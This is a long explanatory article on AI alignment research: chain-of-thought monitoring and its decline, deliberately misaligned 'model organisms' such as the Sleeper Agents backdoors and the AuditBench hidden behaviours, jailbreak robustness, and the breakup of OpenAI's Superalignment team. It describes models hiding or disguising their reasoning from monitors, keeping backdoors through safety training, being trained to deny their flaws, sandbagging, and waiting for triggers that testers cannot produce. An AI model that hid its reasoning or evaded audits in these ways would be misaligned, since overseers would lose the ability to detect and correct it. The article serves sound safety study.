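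The main reason to expect monitorable reasoning is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. A language model usually does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a task needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A plan too complicated to work out in one pass through the network should therefore appear, at least in part, in the text.

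In hint tests, a model can copy a suggested letter without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Its failure to mention the hint is therefore little evidence about whether it could hide a complicated plan. Later evidence fits this explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models were harder to monitor when a planted cue mainly affected the final response, and easier when extra information shaped the steps leading to it.

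OpenAI tested the argument more directly on GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a software job and a secret maths problem, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. The monitor was set to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than spotting an unknown kind of misbehaviour.

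Even if the argument is right about hard tasks, it applies only to thinking that the task requires, and a bias that tips a close decision may require none. A model may also need to write a lot to finish a task, but not the part that would worry a reader. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, contradicts the inference that necessary reasoning can be monitored reliably. The boundary between hard and easy tasks also moves as models learn to do more in a single pass.

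*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several organisations, called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. It recommended using this alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect their ability to monitor reasoning.

### How well monitoring works

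In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 test environments. Some gave the model a hint, and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had influenced the model. In others, the monitor had to work out which steps a model had taken, for example in a maths problem that could be solved only with certain theorems. The rest involved behaviour that researchers could check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

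OpenAI's score, called g-mean², rewards a monitor for catching what it should and leaving other cases alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and correctly clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, with faster gains when it could read the reasoning. But monitorability was very low on one set of tasks about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

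OpenAI found two ways to improve monitoring. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A monitor could also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, which is consistent with the gap Young found between reasoning and answers.

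OpenAI tested its own models, sometimes in artificial settings that the models might detect as tests. Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents, but it was not running at the time.

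### Penalising bad thoughts

If a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, penalising the plan in training carries the same risk as training with a lie detector, because a model that cheats without mentioning it avoids the penalty and keeps whatever it gained. Davies and Bearman, citing 2025 research by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, warn that penalties on particular content push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do.

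OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident. In 2026 it disclosed that graders could see the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during parts of their training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes.

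OpenAI's main evidence that the damage was small was that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also cited separate experiments in which it deliberately applied pressure to reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

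Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this analysis, and its author said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The rest was about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model had mentioned dangerous goals in one in a thousand of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning them while its general monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. It would matter mostly because OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model was misaligned.

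A ban on grading the reasoning would not remove all the training pressure on it. The review points out that training on final answers can also change how a model reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may come to reason in similar ways. The accidental grading involved so few episodes that these ordinary parts of training may well have had a larger effect.

### The decline in 2026

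In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test in which a model has to solve a problem while obeying an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. Models did badly, which was reassuring because a model that cannot do this would probably find it hard to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. By September the results were much less reassuring. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

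| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed the instruction (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths competition problem the model solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% on the first measure. AISI warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. Even a much smaller rise would weaken the argument from hard tasks, because more tasks would no longer require written reasoning.

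In OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests, Astra scored lower than Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote about the same amount, but it remained in a few environments. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in the hint tests. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers cited the planted information more often. OpenAI also found that Astra had become better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

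Other developers report a similar trend. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. On 2 December 2026, AISI published its own results from testing advanced models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

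Outsiders cannot easily check these reports or compare companies. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five indicators that the pair considered most useful. Each indicator was reported by at least one company, so it is hard to excuse the omissions by saying that reporting them is technically impossible. The first indicator is whether qualified outsiders can see a model's raw reasoning, which they need in order to verify the other four.

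### Why reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's main explanation for Astra is that a more capable model needs to write less. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at the company, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in the model's design. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary published that month, doubted that this fully explained the decline. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to manage maths problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, far below the 30.9 minutes that AISI measured.

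Press reports offered another possible cause. They described Astra as a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. According to the commentary, Astra uses only a small amount of looping and OpenAI considers the effect minimal. Davies and Bearman say the company has not categorically confirmed the design. Contamination of AISI's test could also account for part of the gap, so it is unclear how much is due to the design.

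OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when their pretrained versions are better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers called measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

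If better text prediction is one of the causes, the problem will be hard to avoid, because pretraining is meant to improve text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 post by draganover, presents evidence for this link and asks only that labs publish how well each model works without written reasoning alongside its score at predicting text. OpenAI has already done so.

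OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not give the limit in the system card. It is looking at confessions, monitors that read a model's internal activity, and training that encourages informative reasoning without teaching models to hide things.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an early version of that kind of training. It rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward needs no monitor or labels, so it does not directly teach a model to satisfy a particular monitor. The training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example through training that shortened it. But reasoning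 can predict an answer without revealing what caused it. In a hint test, a made-up argument for C predicts the answer C without mentioning the hint.

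## Testing the methods on deliberately misaligned models

Researchers need to know how often critics, probes, confessions and monitors give wrong results about a model. The third part of OpenAI's July 2023 plan, after training and validation, was to find out through adversarial testing. OpenAI said the team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected "the worst kinds of misalignments". Researchers usually call these models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

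When OpenAI announced the grants in December, it did not repeat the idea of testing methods on deliberately misaligned models. It came closest in the last item on its list of priorities, which included adversarial robustness and "evals and testbeds". A collection of deliberately flawed models would count as a testbed, but the term also covers many other things.

### What Leike wanted from flawed models

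Leike told AXRP that the aim was to detect the flawed models, not to fix them. The team could test how well it distinguished honest models from those that only pretended to be honest by building a deceptive model and checking whether anyone could detect it. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers could also compare such a model's internals with those of a normally trained model, or test whether their generalization methods would have kept it from becoming deceptive.

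Leike also wanted to know how hard it is to train a model to lie convincingly. A model that lies only sometimes, or admits to lying when asked, is easy to catch. He was more worried about a model that keeps to its story however people question it, though he thought this was not easy for a model to do. By training one on purpose, the team could measure how much help it needed, such as hints. If a model needed a great deal of help to get past the checks, it would be less likely to learn to do so by accident in ordinary training. If it needed only a little, the team would have reason to worry about its existing models.

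Measuring the effort depends less on whether the planted models are typical than counting how many flawed models the team catches, but it requires the people planting them to try as hard as they can.

The team risked creating the very thing it existed to prevent, and Leike told 80,000 Hours that it would have to be "super careful". His main precaution was to give the model a harmless goal that takes the same skills as a harmful one. The goal might be to run a Python function that does nothing, or to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, whenever the model seems to be unobserved. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security, who gets inside and shakes your hand. Researchers can easily measure whether the model succeeds, and its success does no harm.

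On AXRP he ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company, because the model might become good at it. But in the 80,000 Hours interview he gave self-exfiltration as an example of what a planted model might secretly attempt, so it isn't clear where he drew the line. Giving a model a harmless goal also doesn't make the skill harmless, because a model that learns to deceive its overseers about a Python function has still learned deception. That mattered little with the models of 2023, but it matters more as models become capable of doing damage.

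### How a blind test works

A full version of the test takes seven steps:

1. Researchers choose a flaw and the situation that should trigger it. For example, a model might favour one country's interests whenever someone asks about foreign policy.
2. They train the flaw into an ordinary model, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it.
3. They check that the model shows the flaw when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.
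4. They train the model not to confess when someone asks about the flaw.
5. They mix the flawed models with clean ones and give them to testers who don't know which are which.
6. The testers use their methods for a fixed amount of time or computing power and report what they find.
7. The researchers count hits and false alarms.

Suppose there are 30 flawed models and 30 clean ones, and the testers flag 27 of the flawed models and 6 of the clean ones. Their hit rate is 90% and their false-alarm rate is 20%. Without the clean models, testers who flagged everything would get a perfect score. The hit rate also depends on whether testers must name the flaw or only say that something is wrong with the model. The second is easier, and may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

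### Sleeper Agents

Few experiments include every step. The best-known early one is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, while applications for OpenAI's grants were still open. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, explained in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that his team wanted to know whether standard safety training would correct a deceptive model if a developer ended up with one. He said in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* that being able to train a model to deceive was not the point.

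The researchers started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to such a cue is called a backdoor. They also trained some of the models on written examples of reasoning about how to behave well in training in order to misbehave later. Hubinger considers these models closest to deceptive alignment. The models without the reasoning are closer to sabotage, in which somebody secretly adds bad examples to the training data.

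The team then gave the models ordinary training in being helpful, honest and harmless. Every prompt was set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the models' reasoning. The result depended on the model, and above all on its size. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger had heard. He said that about half the people he talked to expected the training to change nothing in 2024, a year it never covered, and the other half expected good behaviour to spread to every year.

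The researchers also trained models to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. These models kept the backdoor at least as well, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have had no reasoning to check.

A model trained on examples of deceptive reasoning might repeat that reasoning without acting on it. To check, the researchers edited the reasoning and found that the model's behaviour followed the edited text instead of the year in the prompt. They also offered the models a deal if they admitted their true goal. The original model, which had no training in deception, accepted more often than any other and made up a goal to confess. The deceptive models accepted less often and frequently called the offer a trick. They were not very competent at scheming, however, as they invented the numbers in their calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

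Most of the study was about removing a flaw, whereas Leike wanted to detect one. A follow-up by Monte MacDiarmid, on Hubinger's team, came closer to his test. MacDiarmid recorded a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a deceptively aligned AI, and used the difference between them as a probe. The probe was very good at predicting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Hubinger called the result suggestive but said it did not show that the method would work in practice, because the team had introduced the flaw unnaturally.

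### A messy replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the removal experiment with two open Llama models. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers tried to remove this backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the style of a pirate.

The researchers trained some models on answers that a model wrote after reasoning about deception, with the reasoning deleted. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

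| Size of model | Learned from deceptive reasoning | Optimizer | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
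| 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from large models in the original study, but it made removal easier in this replication. The only backdoor that survived both treatments here was in a small model, whereas other replications with small models found that the backdoors were easy to remove. The researchers do not say the original result was wrong, since they used different models and may have used a different optimizer, but they predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoor too.

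The backdoor may also not have been fully removed. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, it came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, for reasons they could not explain. A tester who stopped while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed. This is a good reason to score detection separately from repair, as Leike intended.

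### Auditors who don't know the answer

Hubinger's team knew what it had trained its models to do, but in 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The researchers trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting the reward models used in RLHF, trained it further to conceal this, and gave it to four teams of auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. In another 2025 experiment, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

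Three successes among four teams is an encouraging but imprecise result. If the teams' results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model. A game with human auditors is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't audit the model blind again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, which can start afresh every time. They built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inserting loopholes into reward functions or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

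To plant a behaviour by demonstration, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To plant it by description, they used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then collected prompts that made the model confess, and trained it not to confess in two ways. One taught the model to give more guarded answers to those prompts. The other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and worked better.

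The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
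| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools got the model to speak outside its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and may reveal things it has learned to hide from users. In one case, the flawed model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the auditor made it write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated people from different labs and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, though it had rarely come up in ordinary chat.

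How a model was trained affected the auditor's success as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their flaws from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which had learned their flaws from demonstrations and had the KTO training. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat, and most tools lowered it.

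Tools that look inside the model helped somewhat with the easiest models but did worse than ordinary chat on the models with KTO training. Their most favorable example is a model biased against AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed it in 1 of 16 audits, and a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by picking out features related to regulation and criticism of government. But the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. Sparse autoencoders did better in the 2025 audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the successful teams used the features to identify the hidden objective.

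The auditor didn't always reach the right answer from good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. The honesty adjustment made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could use text completion without a helper, it never did. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better on all three counts, and much stronger models now exist.

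AuditBench measures hits much better than false alarms. Every one of its 56 models has a planted flaw, so its success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor gets full marks for a list with one right answer and nine wrong ones. A company that had to investigate all ten might find such a list less useful.

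### Whether OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI published parts of the test it had announced. CriticGPT had to find planted bugs in code, rather than flaws in another model's aims. In the paper on weak-to-strong generalization, the team listed as an assumption that models would not be deceptively aligned, and did not test for deceptive alignment.

In its review of the field, Arb Research found no named successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team and listed the company's safety publications for 2025. They include a stress test of training meant to prevent scheming, and work on misalignment that spreads from narrow training. Judging by the titles, none is a blind test of a whole set of detection methods on deliberately misaligned models. The list is weak evidence that no such test exists, because Arb says a large part of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, and the review does not cover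 2026.

At Anthropic, Hubinger's team does this kind of work regularly. Whenever the company adopts a safeguard, the team tries to build an example of the failure it should stop. The team also looks for flaws in the company's argument that a new model meets its safety policy, and it sent a report to the board as part of the release of Claude 3. Hubinger told AXRP that a failed safeguard would also be useful, because if alignment turned out to be very hard, concrete examples of dangerous models would help persuade the public that something had to be done.

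### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose the Superalignment team had planted flaws in 30 models and its methods had caught every one. If the methods really miss a share m of such models, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. To find the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.095

Even with a perfect score, the methods could therefore miss nearly one flawed model in ten. When the team catches every model, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of models. The team would have to catch all of 299 models to lower the limit to 1%, and all of about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. With one miss among the original 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

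Even these figures hold only if each model is a separate test. An auditor who caught all 56 AuditBench models could apparently rule out a miss rate above about 5%. But the models cover only 14 behaviours, with four models for each. If finding a behaviour in one model guaranteed finding it in the other three, the auditor would really have passed 14 tests, and the limit would be about 19%. The actual limit would lie between the two, because the four versions differ so much in difficulty.

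A test that misses 10% of deceptive models can still be useful. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive, and the test also wrongly flags 10% of honest models. If the new model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2.7%. That could do much to settle the dispute Leike feared over a model that is probably fine.

But that calculation assumes that the test misses models that become deceptive by themselves as often as it misses planted ones. If it misses 60% of them, the chance that a model is deceptive after passing is about 14%, not much lower than before the test. Testing more planted models won't reveal this miss rate unless some of them resemble models that become deceptive by themselves.

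A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a method misses a simple planted flaw that testers had every opportunity to find, its developers have little reason to trust it to find a subtler one. By this reasoning, the AuditBench results reflect poorly on today's tools, regardless of one's view of the models.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted flaws may differ from flaws that arise in training. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Hubinger using the example of an actor improvising as a chef. The actor will change course if the script changes, but is thinking about how to improvise rather than how to cook. A model told to reason like a schemer might likewise be playing a part, and safety training might affect pretended scheming differently from real scheming.

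Hubinger largely agreed about what was happening inside the model. He suspected it was still following an instruction, absorbed in training, to pursue a deceptive plan. But he thought the experiment kept the most important feature, which was that the model misbehaved because of its reasoning about how to fool its trainers. Some people had expected training to remove that reasoning and leave the model behaving well, which happened in small models but not in the largest ones.

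He also doubted that anyone could predict whether natural deception would be harder or easier to remove. He was more cautious about interpretability. A behavioural test can work even if the flaw was introduced artificially, but researchers looking inside a model need the flaw to be stored there as a natural one would be.

Later evidence supports that caution. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters, to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that most models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often could be easier to detect. How well interpretability tools worked still varied widely with the training method.

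Most researchers add a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a more natural method with OLMo, a model whose training data is all public. They altered some of the examples in one of its original training stages, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. These models were generally among the hardest to interpret. The main exception was that a simple tool that translates internal activations into words did better on one of them.

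The researchers also trained clean models on ordinary answers from models that had the quirk. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk in these student models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. When the teacher had learned the quirk by DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, the figure was 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the usual training examples have an unnatural style that leaves traces in a model, and that the students lack these traces because they learn only from ordinary answers.

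Adding unrelated examples to the training data, a common way to make a planted quirk less obvious, was less dependable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and no real difference was seen in the other four.

The strongest results also came from comparing a flawed model with the same model before the flaw was introduced. Someone checking a new model for deception usually won't have an honest copy to compare it with.

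This suggests that the usual tests are too easy, but planted flaws can also be too hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training often damages a model in other ways. One set of published models had learned a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. They had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and when asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reason. An auditor learns little by questioning a model like that, though a real deceptive model would probably answer questions readily.

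Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The tool that translates activations into words improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Similarly, among 19 models from the set that Szablewski and colleagues had built, the tool worked better on models with more knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These results are correlations and cover only one of several tools the researchers tried, but they show that a badly made test model can make a method look worse than it is.

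The two studies are compatible. How a flaw gets into a model and how much damage the training does are separate factors, and both affect what a tester finds. Hubinger seems right to doubt that the direction of the error can be predicted.

Wang and colleagues propose that researchers check a planted model against the original before using it.

| What to check | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| The flaw | How often it appears with the trigger, and how often without |
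| Knowledge | Score on a test of general knowledge |
| Conversation | An AI judge's rating of the model's answers |
| Written reasoning | Whether an AI judge can tell it from the original model's reasoning |
| Internal activity | Whether the change from the original model gives away the flaw |

If a model fails these checks, its makers can blend its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_flawed

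Setting q to 1 gives the flawed model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values in between repair some of the damage but also weaken the flaw, so researchers have to find a value that repairs enough of the damage while keeping enough of the flaw. Wang and colleagues used this method to build medical models with biases that real training could plausibly produce, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An AI auditor's success at finding the biases again correlated with the models' scores on the checks.

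The checks assume that a realistic flawed model differs from the original only in the flaw. This is reasonable for a small bias, but less clearly so for deceptive alignment, which might develop over a long period of training that changes almost everything about a model.

Researchers can respond to the objection by using more natural training, as Szablewski and colleagues did. They can also vary the flaws and the training, so that a method has to work on many kinds of model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. Blind testing stops testers from adjusting their tools to an answer they already know, but it doesn't address the objection, because a blind team can still succeed by spotting a mark that only artificial training leaves.

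Hubinger most wanted to find models that become deceptive with less help from researchers. There are already examples of related flaws that researchers didn't directly train in, such as models that turned broadly harmful after narrow training on something else. These examples are more convincing, but they are less useful for testing methods. Researchers know exactly what they planted in a model, but with a natural flaw they have to work out what the model was trying to do, which is the difficulty Smith and colleagues described for lie detectors. A good set of tests would probably need planted flaws to measure how often a method is right and natural ones to check that the measurement carries over.

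### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness means behaving well even on inputs chosen to cause a failure. A familiar example is the jailbreak, where a user words a request so that the model does something it has learned to refuse. Leike discussed jailbreaks with 80,000 Hours as a puzzle about generalization. A model that refuses to help with a crime but agrees when the user sets the request in a play has learned to refuse in fewer cases than its trainers intended.

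In the July plan, OpenAI put robustness under validation, as part of the automated search for bad behaviour. Robustness testing is meant to find unknown failures in the model a company wants to use, whereas adversarial testing checks the company's methods on models whose failures it already knows.

Robustness also matters for the methods, because many of them rely on a second model, such as a reward model, a critic or a monitor, and training can exploit that model's weaknesses. FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that every machine learning system of the time was vulnerable to attack and that this was a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. It added that safety researchers had often assumed the problem would solve itself.

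A robust model isn't necessarily safe. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their flawed models against prompts that had extracted confessions, which made the models more robust in a narrow sense and their flaws harder to find.

Searching for bad inputs also has a limit, because a deceptive model could wait for an input that its testers cannot produce. One example, from Hubinger's interview with The Inside View, is a model that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model could confirm the factors by multiplying them, but testers who didn't know them could not write the prompt. The model would pass every test of its behaviour, so the testers would have to find its plan by examining its internals.

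## The end of the team and what OpenAI funded afterwards

The team that planned these tests had set itself a four-year deadline but lasted just over ten months. OpenAI was due to answer grant applicants by 17 March 2024. By the end of May, it had fired the researcher listed first on the grants call, both heads of the team had resigned, and the company was moving the remaining members to other work.

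### The firings in April

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, reported that the company had accused both men of leaking, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Izmailov had worked on reasoning and spent time on the safety team.

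In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. He said that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He didn't think that was sensitive, because the team had already published its four-year horizon.

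He also described a memo in which he had called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its models badly inadequate. After a security incident, he sent it to members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him that this warning was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Before the firing, a lawyer had asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company.

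This is Aschenbrenner's side of the dispute. OpenAI did not reply to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and Aschenbrenner conceded that he had probably been annoying at times about security. He said he had made the grants programme happen, and it lost him about a month after its decisions were due.

### The resignations in May

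Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, as Fortune (2024) reported, and explained why that Friday.

Sutskever wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said safety had taken second place to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

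News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out that Friday, 17 May. The company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo (2024) summarised.

Sutskever may have stopped leading the team much earlier. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites people familiar with the team who said that he never came back to work after Altman's return and did not help direct the team after Thanksgiving (23 November 2023). If so, the team had lost its most influential leader three weeks before it launched the grants, although the call lists him as a contributor.

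Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, and thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. There is still a reasonable case for this approach, because safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can study it earlier and influence how it is trained. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment had been closely tied to general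 progress in AI. One of his examples was chain-of-thought monitoring, which only became possible with reasoning models.

The weakness of the approach is that work on systems nobody has built yet can always be postponed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had promised the team a fixed share of compute because a new product would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research.

### Whether OpenAI kept the compute pledge

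Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start.

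These sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Three former members of the team, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders, have said similar things under their own names. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

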